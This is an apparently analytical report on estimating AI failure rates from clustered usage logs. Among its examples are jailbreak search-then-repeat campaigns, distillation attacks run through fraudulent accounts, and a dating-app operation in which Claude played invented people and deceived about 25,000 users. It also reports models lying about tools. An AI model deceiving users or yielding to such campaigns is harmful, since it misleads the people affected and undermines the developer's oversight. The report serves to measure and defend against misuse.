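For rare events, the variance-to-mean ratio is also a design effect, which is the actual variance divided by the variance under independence. This is because independent sessions would produce a count whose variance almost equals its mean. If the weeks are independent of one another, the 100 conversations in the bursty log give about as much evidence about the long-run rate as five independent conversations.

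Growth in traffic can also raise the ratio. If a product's traffic doubles over a year, almost every count rises with it, so an analyst should first adjust each week's count for that week's traffic.

### When an outside cause raises everyone's rate

After an earthquake, many people ask a chatbot how to treat injuries or whether a damaged house is safe. The earthquake makes all of them more likely to ask, even though they don't influence one another. A Cox process describes this with a rate that changes at random and events that arrive independently given that rate.

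Let M be the number of events that a given week's conditions would produce on average. The actual count N varies for two reasons: chance within the week, and changes in M between weeks. Its variance is

Var(N) = E(M) + Var(M),

where E(M) is the average of M. Dividing by the mean gives

variance-to-mean ratio = 1 + Var(M) / E(M).

Suppose M is 10 in nine weeks out of ten and 60 in the tenth, when there is a disaster. The mean of M is 15 and its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 50² = 225, so the ratio is 1 + 225/15 = 16. A year of data would contain about 780 of these sessions, with an effective sample size of about 49.

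The ratio also depends on how common the events are. If c is the standard deviation of M divided by its average μ, the ratio is 1 + c²μ. In the example, c is 1. A product with a hundredth of the traffic would see only 0.15 such sessions a week, and its ratio would be 1.15, even though its sessions are just as concentrated in disasters. An analyst couldn't distinguish 1.15 from 1 with a year of data. To find bursts, an analyst should count high-stakes contexts instead of failures, which are usually too rare for the test to work.

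### When events trigger other events

Events can also cause further events of the same kind. A viral prompt spreads this way, and so did the attack on Hugging Face, where agents recruited one another through a message board. The usual model is the Hawkes process, which Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024) defines it by its rate at time t, which can take the form

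λ(t) = ν + b Σ φ(t − tᵢ).

Here ν is the background rate at which events occur without a trigger, and the sum runs over all earlier events, at times tᵢ. φ describes how an event's influence fades over time. The area under φ is 1, so each event directly triggers b others on average.

*A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) describes an equivalent view, due to Hawkes and Oakes. Background events form a Poisson process, and each one starts a cluster by triggering others, which may trigger more. The average cluster contains the first event, b events that it triggers, b² that those trigger, and so on:

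1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1 / (1 − b).

This requires b to be below 1, since otherwise the average cluster would be infinitely large. Over periods much longer than a cluster lasts, the variance-to-mean ratio is 1/(1 − b)², which is also the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen event belongs to.

| b | Share of events that another event triggered | Average cluster size | Variance-to-mean ratio |
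|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 4 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 10 | 100 |

Suppose that 3.75 people a week start a certain kind of conversation without a trigger, and that b is 0.75. The log will contain an average of 3.75 × 4 = 15 such conversations a week, with a ratio of 16. Both figures match those in the disaster example.

### Telling the two mechanisms apart

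An analyst with only weekly totals may be unable to tell whether a disaster raised everyone's rate or a few people set off a chain. Exact times help but can still mislead. *The statistical physics of discovering exogenous and endogenous factors* (Koyama and Shinomoto, 2020) shows that when events trigger one another but the analysis allows only for a changing outside rate, it may find changes in that rate that never occurred. This can happen once b, the average number of events each event directly triggers, exceeds about 0.29. At that threshold, the average cluster contains only 1.4 events and the variance-to-mean ratio is 2.

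Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and infer that events triggered one another when only the background rate changed. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) describes a simulation of financial data in which the rate shifted over time but no event triggered another. A standard Hawkes model, fitted to successive two-month windows covering 14 years, still gave an estimate of b close to 1 in almost every window. A check of the model's fit didn't reveal the error. According to *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024), the same mistake has affected models of earthquakes, and avoiding it requires letting the background rate vary.

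*Cox-Hawkes* (2022) combines the two mechanisms in a single model. In its influenza example, a virus jumping from birds to people is an outside event, while later infections between people are triggered ones. Koyama and Shinomoto's method also allows for both. When they applied it to a debate on a social network, its estimates of outside and triggered activity were close to the numbers of first comments and follow-up comments. In a usage log, users who mention an earthquake or paste a prompt they saw online might provide similar evidence.

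This distinction determines whether more users would provide more evidence. The next table compares the two examples over a year, with the original number of users and with twice as many. The new users are assumed to face the same disasters as the old ones, but to start separate chains with the same b in the Hawkes example.

| | Cox example | Hawkes example |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions of this kind | 780 | 780 |
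| Variance-to-mean ratio | 16 | 16 |
| Effective sessions | 49 | 49 |
| Sessions with twice the users | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| Ratio with twice the users | 31 | 16 |
| Effective sessions with twice the users | 50 | 98 |

Doubling the number of users doubles the evidence in the Hawkes example but adds almost none in the Cox example, where the number of weeks limits the effective sample size to 52.

### Suicide and imitation

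The best evidence about bursts of high-stakes situations comes from sources outside AI: death records, helpline calls and web searches. Suicide is one of the clearest cases. Suicides can rise after publicity about one, a pattern researchers call the "Werther effect", after Goethe's novel.

*The Werther Effect of Two Celebrity Suicides* reports 283 suicides in South Korea in the week before an actress took her own life in 2008 and 515 in the week after. If suicides occurred independently and at the same rate in both weeks, the difference between the counts would have a standard deviation of about 28, so a rise of 232 is far too large to be chance. After a former president's suicide in 2009, the weekly number rose from 331 to 442. Over three weeks, the number rose by 62 percent after the actress's death but by only 5 percent after the former president's, and the smaller rise could easily be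 chance.

The rise in suicides also varied across later Korean cases. *The Werther effect following the suicides of three korean celebrities (2017–2018)* found a significant rise in total suicides after two of the three deaths. Among people aged 10 to 29, the rise was significant after all three.

In the United States, Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes (2018), in *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams*, compared the number of suicides after the actor's death in August 2014 with a forecast based on earlier years. They expected 16,849 suicides from August to December and counted 18,690, an excess of 1,841, or 10.9 percent of the expected number. (They give 9.85 percent, which is the excess as a share of the observed number.)

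A death like this fits both models. It seems to trigger other suicides, as in a Hawkes process, and news coverage also makes it an outside cause that reaches millions of people at once. *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* (Shaman, Kandula and colleagues, 2024) modelled several of these routes together, using suicide deaths and calls to the US national suicide helpline. The model estimates how strongly the memory of people who have died affects those already thinking about suicide. This estimate tripled after Williams's death and returned to its earlier level after two weeks, but the number of people thinking about suicide stayed high for longer. Calls to the helpline also spiked.

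Shaman and colleagues caution that their estimates depend on the form of the model and on its assumptions, including that contagion accounts for 10 percent of suicides. An earlier study put the share of youth suicides that occur in clusters at 0.8 to 10.3 percent. The assumed 10 percent is near the top of that range, and a cluster doesn't prove contagion.

A triggered share of 10 percent can correspond to very different amounts of clustering. In a Hawkes process with b equal to 0.1, the triggered events are spread across many small chains, and the variance-to-mean ratio is only 1.2. Suppose instead, as an extreme case, that Williams's death triggered all 1,841 excess deaths and that no other death triggered any. The triggered share would again be about 10 percent, but the cluster containing a randomly chosen death would have 182 members on average.

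The same event can also produce a burst in one country but not another. Shaman and colleagues cite studies that found excess suicides in Canada and Australia after Williams's death, but no significant increase in England and Wales.

### Helplines and searches during emergencies

*Mental health concerns during the COVID-19 pandemic as revealed by helpline calls* (Brülhart, Klotzbücher and colleagues, 2021) covers 8 million calls from 19 countries. Call volume peaked six weeks after the initial outbreak, at 35 percent above its pre-pandemic level. The increase was much larger at some services. Weekly calls to the US Disaster Distress Helpline, which advertised counselling for people affected by the pandemic, rose from around 500 to around 3,000.

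The mix of calls also changed. The share of calls about fears, including fear of infection, rose by 2.4 percentage points during the first wave, while the share about suicide did not change significantly. Calls to the US suicide helpline were no higher in the first wave than in the same period of 2019.

Israel's experience in 2023 was similar. *Suicidality Calls to National Helpline After a Terror Attack and War* (Blum and Zalsman, 2025) reports that total contacts with a national helpline rose sharply on 7 October, the day of the attack. But suicide-related calls fell from 1,887 in the three months before the attack to 1,663 in the three months after. A developer can't assume that a national emergency will bring every kind of high-stakes conversation at once. The variance-to-mean ratio for distress in general may be a poor guide to the ratio for suicide, so conversations in each context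 need to be counted separately.

Searches about treatments can be even more concentrated. *Search Interest in Alleged COVID-19 Treatments During the Pandemic* (Ricotta, Lawler and colleagues, 2026) studied US search interest in hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some people promoted as a treatment for COVID-19. The median level of interest from 2020 to 2022 was 2.2 on a scale where the peak is 100, so people searched for the drug about 45 times as often at the peak as on a typical day.

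News coverage seems to have been an important shared cause. In states where people were searching for hydroxychloroquine, a one-unit rise in Ricotta and colleagues' scaled measure of coverage was associated with 21.3 percent more searches on the same day. The association between searches and later coverage was much weaker. A third factor, such as a politician's speech, could have raised both coverage and searches.

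A burst can peak on the day of the event that prompts it. *Impact of Trump's Promotion of Unproven COVID-19 Treatments and Subsequent Internet Trends* found that searches for chloroquine and purchases of it peaked on 19 March 2020, the day of a White House briefing. A second peak came on 23 March, after news that chloroquine had poisoned someone. If a chatbot gave bad advice about the drug, many of those failures would fall within a few days.

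These records show that people seek help in bursts, but not how many of those people would turn to a chatbot. The surge in a usage log could be larger than the surge in calls, because a chatbot can answer many more people at once than a helpline can. Several helplines couldn't answer every call early in the pandemic, so Brülhart and colleagues treat the call totals as a lower bound on demand.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that groups conversations with Anthropic's Claude models by topic without requiring staff to read them. Anthropic used it to watch for unusual use in the months before the 2024 US elections, and again after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer. The paper describes what people were doing, such as asking for explanations of the US political system, but doesn't give weekly counts that would show the size of a burst.

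### Why ordinary requests vary less

Requests for help with a spreadsheet have many unrelated causes. One person has a tax deadline, another has a new job, and a third can't get a formula to work. When one cause produces fewer requests than usual, another is likely to produce more, so the total changes relatively little from week to week.

If a kind of request has k independent causes of equal size, and the rate from each has a relative standard deviation of c, the total rate has a relative standard deviation of c/√k. With 100 causes and a c of 1, this is 0.1. In that case, 52 weeks of requests can be worth up to 5,200 independent requests for estimating the long-run rate, compared with 52 if there is only one cause.

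Ordinary requests also have some shared causes, such as school holidays and exam seasons. These return every year, so a log covering a full year will contain requests prompted by them, but it may contain none prompted by an earthquake, an epidemic or a celebrity's suicide.

This argument concerns how often people make ordinary requests. How often a model answers them badly can still change suddenly, because a change to the model affects every request.

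### Updates as a shared cause

When a developer updates a model or its system prompt, the change can affect all of the model's sessions on the same day. For example, when calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, a new kind of failure began in sessions with unrelated users at the same time.

Williams and colleagues also measured known failures across four models in the GPT-5 series. Hateful content appeared in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5, 38.0 from GPT-5.1, 17.8 from GPT-5.2 and 39.0 from GPT-5.4. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, while the rate of asking for needless confirmation fell from 45 to 18. An update can make one kind of failure more common and another less common.

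These differences limit how well we can predict the next model's failure rate from past models. The four rates of hateful content have a standard deviation of about half their average. At those rates, the 1.3 million conversations that Williams and colleagues sampled would contain about 400 such failures. If the four models were independent draws from a population of possible models, those 400 failures would predict the next model's rate no better than about 14 independent ones.

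The rates may also have changed because users asked for different things. To isolate this effect, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's in the same test environment. Switching between the two sets of conversations never changed a failure's rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. This is reassuring, but the comparison covers only two periods.

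For the median kind of failure, the rate varied more from week to week within a deployment than between adjacent deployments. Above the 75th percentile, however, the largest changes between deployments exceeded the largest changes within them. So for a typical failure, the week in which a developer collects data may matter more than which of two successive models it studies.

This result has several limitations. OpenAI changed system prompts and made other adjustments during the deployments, which may have caused some of the variation within a deployment. Williams and colleagues also excluded weeks with small samples, as well as GPT-5.4, because its data didn't cover a comparable part of the deployment.

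Chance probably accounts for some of the variation too. The roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5 cover about 14 weeks, which is about 14,000 a week. At 11.4 per 100,000, an average week would contain only 1.6 cases of hateful content. Even if the rate were constant, there would probably be at least one week with no cases and another with four or more. A variance-to-mean ratio for each kind of failure would help separate real changes from this noise.

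Updates are easier to deal with than outside crises in one respect, because the developer knows when each update happened. It can divide the log at those points and estimate a separate rate for each part. But a bad update and a crisis can coincide.

Suppose a log contains 10 conversations with suicidal users in a normal week and 60 in a crisis week. The model mishandles 1 percent of them, or 5 percent after a bad update. If crises and bad updates each affect one week in ten, independently of each other, they coincide in one week in 100. The average number of failures is 0.1 in a week with neither and 3 in a week with both. About 14 percent of all failures therefore occur in the 1 percent of weeks with both.

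### Resampling whole weeks

An analyst can estimate the error in a rate by resampling the log, a method called the bootstrap. In the simplest version, the analyst draws sessions at random from the log, with replacement, until the new sample has as many sessions as the original, then calculates the rate in that sample. The analyst repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the resulting rates is an estimate of the standard error.

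Drawing individual sessions breaks up the bursts and treats every session as independent. The analyst can preserve the bursts by drawing whole weeks instead. For the bursty log in the first table, the analyst would draw ten weeks at random from the original ten, with replacement, so some weeks could appear several times and others not at all.

Suppose each of those weeks contains 100,000 sessions, so conversations with suicidal users occur at a rate of 100 per million. Resampling sessions gives a standard error of 10 per million, and resampling weeks gives 43. The busy sixth week causes most of the difference. About 35 percent of the logs made by resampling weeks don't include it, and their average rate is 56 per million. About 26 percent include it at least twice.

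The blocks need to be longer than the bursts. Helpline calls during the first wave of COVID-19 rose and fell over about two months. An analyst who drew single weeks from such a period would treat the weeks of one burst as unrelated events, and the standard error would be too small. Longer blocks avoid this, but a year contains only six blocks of two months, compared with 52 weeks, which brings back the problem of having too few clusters.

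A more serious weakness is that resampling can only reuse weeks already in the log. If the bursty log had ended after five weeks, it would have contained 23 conversations with suicidal users in 500,000 sessions, a rate of 46 per million. Resampling weeks, the method designed to allow for bursts, would give a standard error of 4.6 per million and a 95 percent interval of about 37 to 55. Resampling sessions would give a wider interval, about 27 to 65. Neither interval contains the full ten-week rate of 100 per million, and the one from resampling weeks is more misleading because it is narrower.

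If a crisis occurs in one week out of 50, independently of other weeks, a log covering 13 weeks has a 77 percent chance of containing no crisis. The variance-to-mean ratio of such a log will probably be close to 1, so the test for bursts won't show that anything is missing.

Developers then have to estimate the size of a possible burst from other sources. A developer could assume, for example, that conversations about disasters would rise sixfold, as calls to the Disaster Distress Helpline did. If the log contains ten such conversations a week and the model mishandles 2 percent of them, the expected number of failures would rise from 0.2 to 1.2 a week.

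This estimate assumes that people would use a chatbot as they use a helpline, and that the model would perform as well in a crisis as it does now. The second assumption is doubtful if a crisis leads people to ask new questions. For example, nobody was asking in 2019 whether hydroxychloroquine cured COVID-19, and median US search interest in the drug that year was 0.5 on a scale where its later peak was 100.

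## Coordinated campaigns

A coordinated campaign is a set of sessions that one person or organisation runs towards a single goal. The people behind it try different prompts, drop the ones that fail and repeat the ones that work. Each success therefore makes the cluster larger, whereas Kish's formula treats cluster sizes as fixed in advance. A surge of use after an earthquake is different, because people turn to the chatbot however well the model answers them.

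### Search, then repeat

Suppose an actor wants a model to produce something it normally refuses to produce. Each new attempt succeeds with probability s = 0.001, independently of the others. The chance that the first success comes on attempt k is (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹s, and the average value of k is 1/s, or 1,000 attempts. The actor then repeats the successful prompt r = 10,000 times, and for simplicity it works every time. With an average search, the share of the actor's sessions that contain a failure is about

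r / (1/s + r) = 10,000 / 11,000 ≈ 91%.

The log contains only one successful search, and all of these failures come from it. An analyst who treated the 11,000 sessions as independent would report a failure rate of 91 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 90.4 to 91.4 percent. But if the one success came on the 1,000th attempt, the 95 percent interval for s runs from 0.000025 to 0.0037, and its upper end is nearly 150 times its lower end.

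Many actors would give up before 1,000 attempts. Suppose that 100 actors each stop after 100 attempts without a success. About 9.5 percent will find a working prompt and repeat it 10,000 times each. The expected numbers of attempts and repeats fall in the same proportion, so about 91 percent of sessions still contain failures. The log then has three different failure rates, depending on the unit counted.

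| Unit | Failure rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Search attempt | 0.1% | How hard is it to find a prompt that works? |
| Campaign | 9.5% | How likely is the next actor to succeed? |
| Session | 91% | What share of these actors' sessions failed? |

If the developer makes the model ten times harder to exploit, reducing s to 0.0001, the rate per campaign falls from 9.5 percent to 1 percent. The rate per session falls only to 50 percent, which makes a large improvement look modest.

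If the developer blocks the one prompt that an actor has been repeating, the model's failures with that actor stop at once, although the actor may be able to find another prompt as easily as before. Comparing the weeks before and after the fix would then make the model look far safer than it is.

Deleting repeated prompts can ruin an estimate of the per-session rate, but it helps answer questions about s. It leaves roughly a thousand different attempts, one of which succeeded.

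The right unit for measuring harm depends on what the outputs do. Ten thousand fraudulent messages may reach 10,000 victims, so each one can add to the harm. If the outputs are 10,000 copies of a recipe for a poison, the first accounts for most of the harm.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts by campaign and gives a total of over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. If the networks arose independently, a count of 40 would have a standard error of about 16 percent, regardless of how many sessions they ran. The count excludes networks that OpenAI missed or chose not to report.

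One real campaign closely followed the search-then-repeat pattern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for getting it to reveal its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the lab used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic doesn't say how many worked. Twelve successes would put s at about 0.001, but they would be weaker evidence than twelve independent discoveries if some of the techniques were variations on one idea.

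### Harm that no single session shows

In late September 2024, Clio, Anthropic's topic-grouping system, found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Tamkin and colleagues report that many accounts had used similarly structured prompts to ask Claude for search keywords about the same topic. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's usage policy, but the policy also forbids coordinated abuse, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

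Miles McCain, one of Clio's developers, said in Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* that generating keywords for your own blog is fine, but doing it abusively across many free accounts is a problem. Anthropic already had classifiers that looked for spam. The network stood out as an "island" on Clio's map of topics because its accounts did almost nothing except ask for keywords.

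A grader that judged each of these conversations separately would have correctly found no failures. A million such conversations would put a tight bound on the rate of policy-breaking conversations but not on the number of spam networks, which a developer can count only by grading groups of accounts.

Clio can't supply a complete count either. Tamkin and colleagues say it can't prove that a behaviour is absent, and that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse because it looks for patterns across many conversations. In the search-then-repeat model, Clio would probably find the 10,000 similar repeats more easily than the thousand varied attempts before them, and it could miss an actor who needed only one success.

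A dating-app operation that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 was also undetectable from single exchanges, and it did more harm. A studio based in China ran more than 20 apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks in April, these personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 real people. The studio had advertised the service to them as fully human. The system prompt looked like one for ordinary role-play. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

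The natural way to measure the harm is to count the 25,000 people. But the whole operation is closer to one trial in an estimate of how often Claude would go along with such a scheme, because a single operator wrote the instructions behind all 2.36 million messages.

### Distillation campaigns

The largest campaigns with published sizes involve distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs of covertly distilling Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges. It attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 13 million to MiniMax.

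The effective sample size of these exchanges depends heavily on the choice of cluster. The published minimums add up to 16.55 million exchanges, an average of about 690 per account. If the accounts were equally active and ρ were 0.05, clustering by account would give a design effect of about 35 and an effective sample size of about 467,000 exchanges. Clustering by the three labs instead, with the same ρ, would give an effective sample size of about 30.

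Anthropic later reported a much larger campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 and a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The operators added the same prompt to every request. If that prompt affected how Claude failed and ρ were again 0.05, the 151 million exchanges would provide about as much information as 20 independent ones.

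The measured size of a campaign can also change as an investigation continues. According to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had reported 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June to US senators in June. The later total is five times as large, although the two periods overlap. Traffic after the first count may explain most of the difference, but Anthropic may also have linked more accounts to the campaign.

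Anthropic made these attributions itself, and not everyone accepts them. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said the June accusation was meant to hold back China's technology. Anthropic named SenseTime too in its September report. But Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that US agencies, including the FBI, accused Alibaba and five other Chinese companies of systematically mining American models. To calculate a standard error, an analyst needs to know which accounts worked together, but not who directed them.

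The campaigns also responded to Anthropic's actions. Anthropic says that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

Actors can also switch models, which makes failure rates hard to compare. Anthropic says that Zhipu, another Chinese lab, tried to extract cyber capabilities from Anthropic's Fable model and gave up after the model's safeguards degraded the attempts. Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another company's model because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker. Fable's log therefore contains fewer attacks. If those two models became unavailable, actors like Zhipu might try much harder with Fable, and its past log would be a poor guide to how often they would succeed.

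### When accounts and actors don't match

One actor can look like thousands of users in usage logs. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking actor who used each ChatGPT account for one conversation, to make one small improvement to a piece of malware, and then abandoned it. Clustering by account doesn't correct for this, because each cluster contains one session and the design effect is exactly 1. Keeping one session per account doesn't help either, because it keeps every session in the campaign.

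An analyst who clusters by similar text instead may mistake unconnected people for one actor. Clio found a large group of accounts that used an identical, complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. Tamkin and colleagues say Anthropic investigated the accounts further and judged them to be coordinated. But a popular jailbreak such as EroticaChan, which 88 WildChat users had copied from the internet, could look much the same from the text alone.

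Mistaking a popular prompt for a coordinated campaign may have little effect on the standard error of a failure rate, because failures caused by the same prompt belong in one cluster whether one person sent it or 88 did. But the mistake matters for predicting whether the failures will continue. Removing an actor's accounts may end a campaign, at least for a while, whereas new people can keep discovering a popular prompt. The mistake also matters if a developer excludes campaigns when estimating the failure rate for ordinary users, because the estimate will then omit failures that those users encountered.

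Such mistakes can also harm users. Tamkin and colleagues say Anthropic doesn't take automated enforcement action based on Clio's output, because a suspicious cluster may include people who have done nothing wrong.

Many people can also share a single account. Anthropic found that one account asking for help with research on poxviruses belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. The customers had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

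Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Clustering these requests by account would be wrong. If something in Moonshot's set-up caused a failure, all the requests would form one cluster. If the failure depended on what a customer asked, the customers would be the clusters, but the accounts don't identify them.

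Other records can help show which accounts belong together. Anthropic used IP addresses and request details, and it noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. But accounts that share infrastructure don't always belong to the same actor. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

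When the grouping is uncertain, an analyst can calculate the standard error under more than one assumption about it. Suppose a million sessions contain 1,000 failures, each from a different account. If the accounts are unconnected and used different prompts, the standard error is about 32 per million. If one actor ran all 1,000 accounts, it is about 1,000 per million, as large as the estimated rate.

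## What a log without failures shows when sessions are clustered

Clustering leaves the average number of failures in a log unchanged, but it can make a log with no failures far more likely.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 templates, each used 1,000 times. Among all the templates that people might use, one in 10,000 makes the model fail half the time, and the others never cause a failure. The overall rate is 50 per million, so a log of a million sessions contains 50 failures on average. If failures were independent, only about two logs in 10²² would contain none. Here, a log has no failures whenever it happens to include no bad template, and the chance of that is

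(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%.

Most of the other logs include one bad template and about 500 failures. A developer who applied the rule of three to a log without failures would conclude that the failure rate is below 3 per million, but the true rate is nearly 17 times that limit.

### Detection-equivalent sample size

The detection-equivalent sample size, introduced earlier, is based on a log's chance of containing at least one failure. Let P₀ be the probability that the log contains none. Independent sessions numbering N would all be clean with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to P₀ and taking logarithms gives

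detection-equivalent sample size = ln P₀ / ln(1 − p).

In the example, ln P₀ is about −0.1 and ln(1 − p) is about −0.00005, so the million sessions are equivalent to 2,000 independent ones. The effective sample size, which is based on variance, is almost the same. Because ρ is very close to 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.5 = 500.5, and a million divided by 500.5 is about 2,000.

The two measures can also differ greatly. Suppose one template in 10,000 always causes a failure, and one in 100 causes a failure once per 1,000 uses. The templates that always fail contribute 100 failures per million sessions and those that occasionally fail contribute 10, so the overall rate is 110 per million. Since ten of every eleven failures come from templates that always fail, ρ is about 0.91. The design effect is about 909 and the effective sample size is about 1,100. With this failure rate, 1,100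 independent sessions would have an 89 percent chance of containing no failures.

A mild template has a 63 percent chance of causing at least one failure in 1,000 uses, so about 0.64 percent of all templates in the log will cause a failure. The true chance of a clean log, in which none of the 1,000 templates causes a failure, is (1 − 0.0064)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2 percent. The detection-equivalent sample size is therefore about 59,000, more than 50 times the effective sample size.

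The measures differ because they average over clusters differently. When few clusters contain failures, the detection-equivalent sample size is roughly n divided by the average number of failures in a cluster that has any. The effective sample size is roughly n divided by the average number of failures in the cluster containing a randomly chosen failure. In the example, a log has on average 110 failures in 6.4 templates, or about 17 per failing template. But most failures belong to a template with 1,000 of them, so the average for a randomly chosen failure is 909. The second average is never smaller than the first, so for rare failures the detection-equivalent sample size is at least as large as the effective sample size.

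A clean log would be strong evidence against this mixture of templates as a whole, but only weak evidence against the templates that always fail. If those were the only bad templates, 90 percent of logs would be clean, even though the templates that always fail cause ten times as many failures as the mild ones.

Uneven cluster sizes can also reduce the effective sample size much more than the detection-equivalent sample size. In the earlier example of a million sessions in 10,000 clusters with a ρ of 0.05, the effective sample size fell from 168,000 when every cluster had 100 sessions to 58,000 when 9,000 clusters had 50 sessions each and 1,000 had 550. If ρ is 0.05 because bad clusters fail once in 20 sessions, the detection-equivalent sample size falls only from 199,000 to 186,000. A bad cluster with 50 sessions already has a 92 percent chance of producing at least one failure, so uneven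 cluster sizes hardly affect detection, but the occasional large bad cluster makes the number of failures much more variable.

### Why ρ isn't enough

Two kinds of clustering can have the same ρ and the same cluster sizes but different chances of producing a clean log. In the beta-binomial model, each cluster's failure rate comes from a beta distribution with mean θ, and ρ is 1/(d + 1). The probability that all m sessions in a cluster are clean is the product of

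1 − dθ / (d + k)

over k = 0, 1, …, m − 1. When θ is small, the cluster's detection-equivalent sample size is the sum of d/(d + k) over the same values of k. The first session counts as one, the next as d/(d + 1), the next as d/(d + 2), and so on. Each session adds less than the one before, because every clean session makes it more likely that the cluster's failure rate is close to zero.

If ρ is 0.05, then d is 19 and a cluster of 100 sessions has a detection-equivalent sample size of about 35. The total for 10,000 such clusters is 353,000. If instead a few bad clusters fail once in 20 sessions, the total is 199,000. The effective sample size is 168,000 in both cases.

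The beta-binomial figure is larger because that model includes many clusters with low but positive failure rates, which produce isolated failures that are easy to detect. The figure also keeps rising as clusters grow. A cluster of 10,000 sessions counts as about 120 independent sessions for detection, but it can never count as more than 20 for variance.

### What a clean log can rule out

The next table is for the earlier log with 1,000 templates used 1,000 times each. It gives the highest overall failure rate compatible with a clean log at 95 percent confidence, if all bad templates cause failures equally often.

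| How often a bad template causes a failure | Detection-equivalent sessions | Upper bound (per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 uses | 952,000 | 3.1 |
| Once in 1,000 uses | 632,000 | 4.7 |
| Once in 100 uses | 100,000 | 30 |
| Once in 10 uses | 10,000 | 300 |
| Every second use | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Every use | 1,000 | 3,000 |

A developer can't tell from a clean log which row applies, so without other evidence about how failures cluster, they can claim only the bound in the last row, which is the rule of three applied to the number of templates. Evidence from outside the log can justify a tighter bound. For instance, if similar failures in earlier models never affected more than a tenth of any template's uses, the developer could argue for a bound of 300 per million.

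Plant inspectors face the same difficulty when they check shipments for pests, which tend to gather in the same parts of a field and therefore in the same boxes. The International Plant Protection Convention's standard *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) says that inspectors should ideally use a beta-binomial distribution to decide how many units to inspect, but that this requires knowing how strongly the pests cluster, which they generally don't know. The standard allows simpler formulas that ignore clustering, with a warning that the true confidence level falls as clustering increases.

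The standard also says that clustering always makes an infestation harder to find, though usually not by much. In a comment on the draft that the International Plant Protection Convention published, a reviewer correctly objected that clustering makes no difference if inspectors draw individual units at random from the whole consignment. For example, a consignment might have 10,000 boxes of 100 apples, with pests in 1 percent of the apples, all of them in 100 completely infested boxes. An inspector who draws 300 apples at random will miss the pests about 5 percent of the time, while one who checks all 300 apples in three random boxes will miss them 97 percent of the time.

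A developer who grades random sessions from last month's traffic to learn about that month is like the inspector who draws individual apples. For questions about future use, last month's templates and events are more like the three boxes.

The International Plant Protection Convention also forbids inspectors from repeating a correctly drawn sample in the hope of a different result. This rule would be good for developers too. If a single sample has a 5 percent chance of being misleadingly clean, a developer who draws up to ten independent samples and reports the first clean one has a 40 percent chance of misleading readers.

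### OpenAI's deployment simulation

In OpenAI's deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues replay real conversations to forecast how often a new model will fail. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of failure, while GPT-5 graders label them for 20 known kinds. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers repeat the measurements on its real traffic and compare the results with their forecasts.

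Of the study's 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The main experiments excluded Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as well as the API traffic and other data described earlier. The sampled conversations are therefore probably closer to independent, but they provide less evidence about operators that run thousands of similar sessions.

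Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had caused trouble before. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. But the 13 cases come from only three releases, and a single change to a model can make several kinds of content more common at once, so these cases are weaker evidence than 13 independent forecasts would be.

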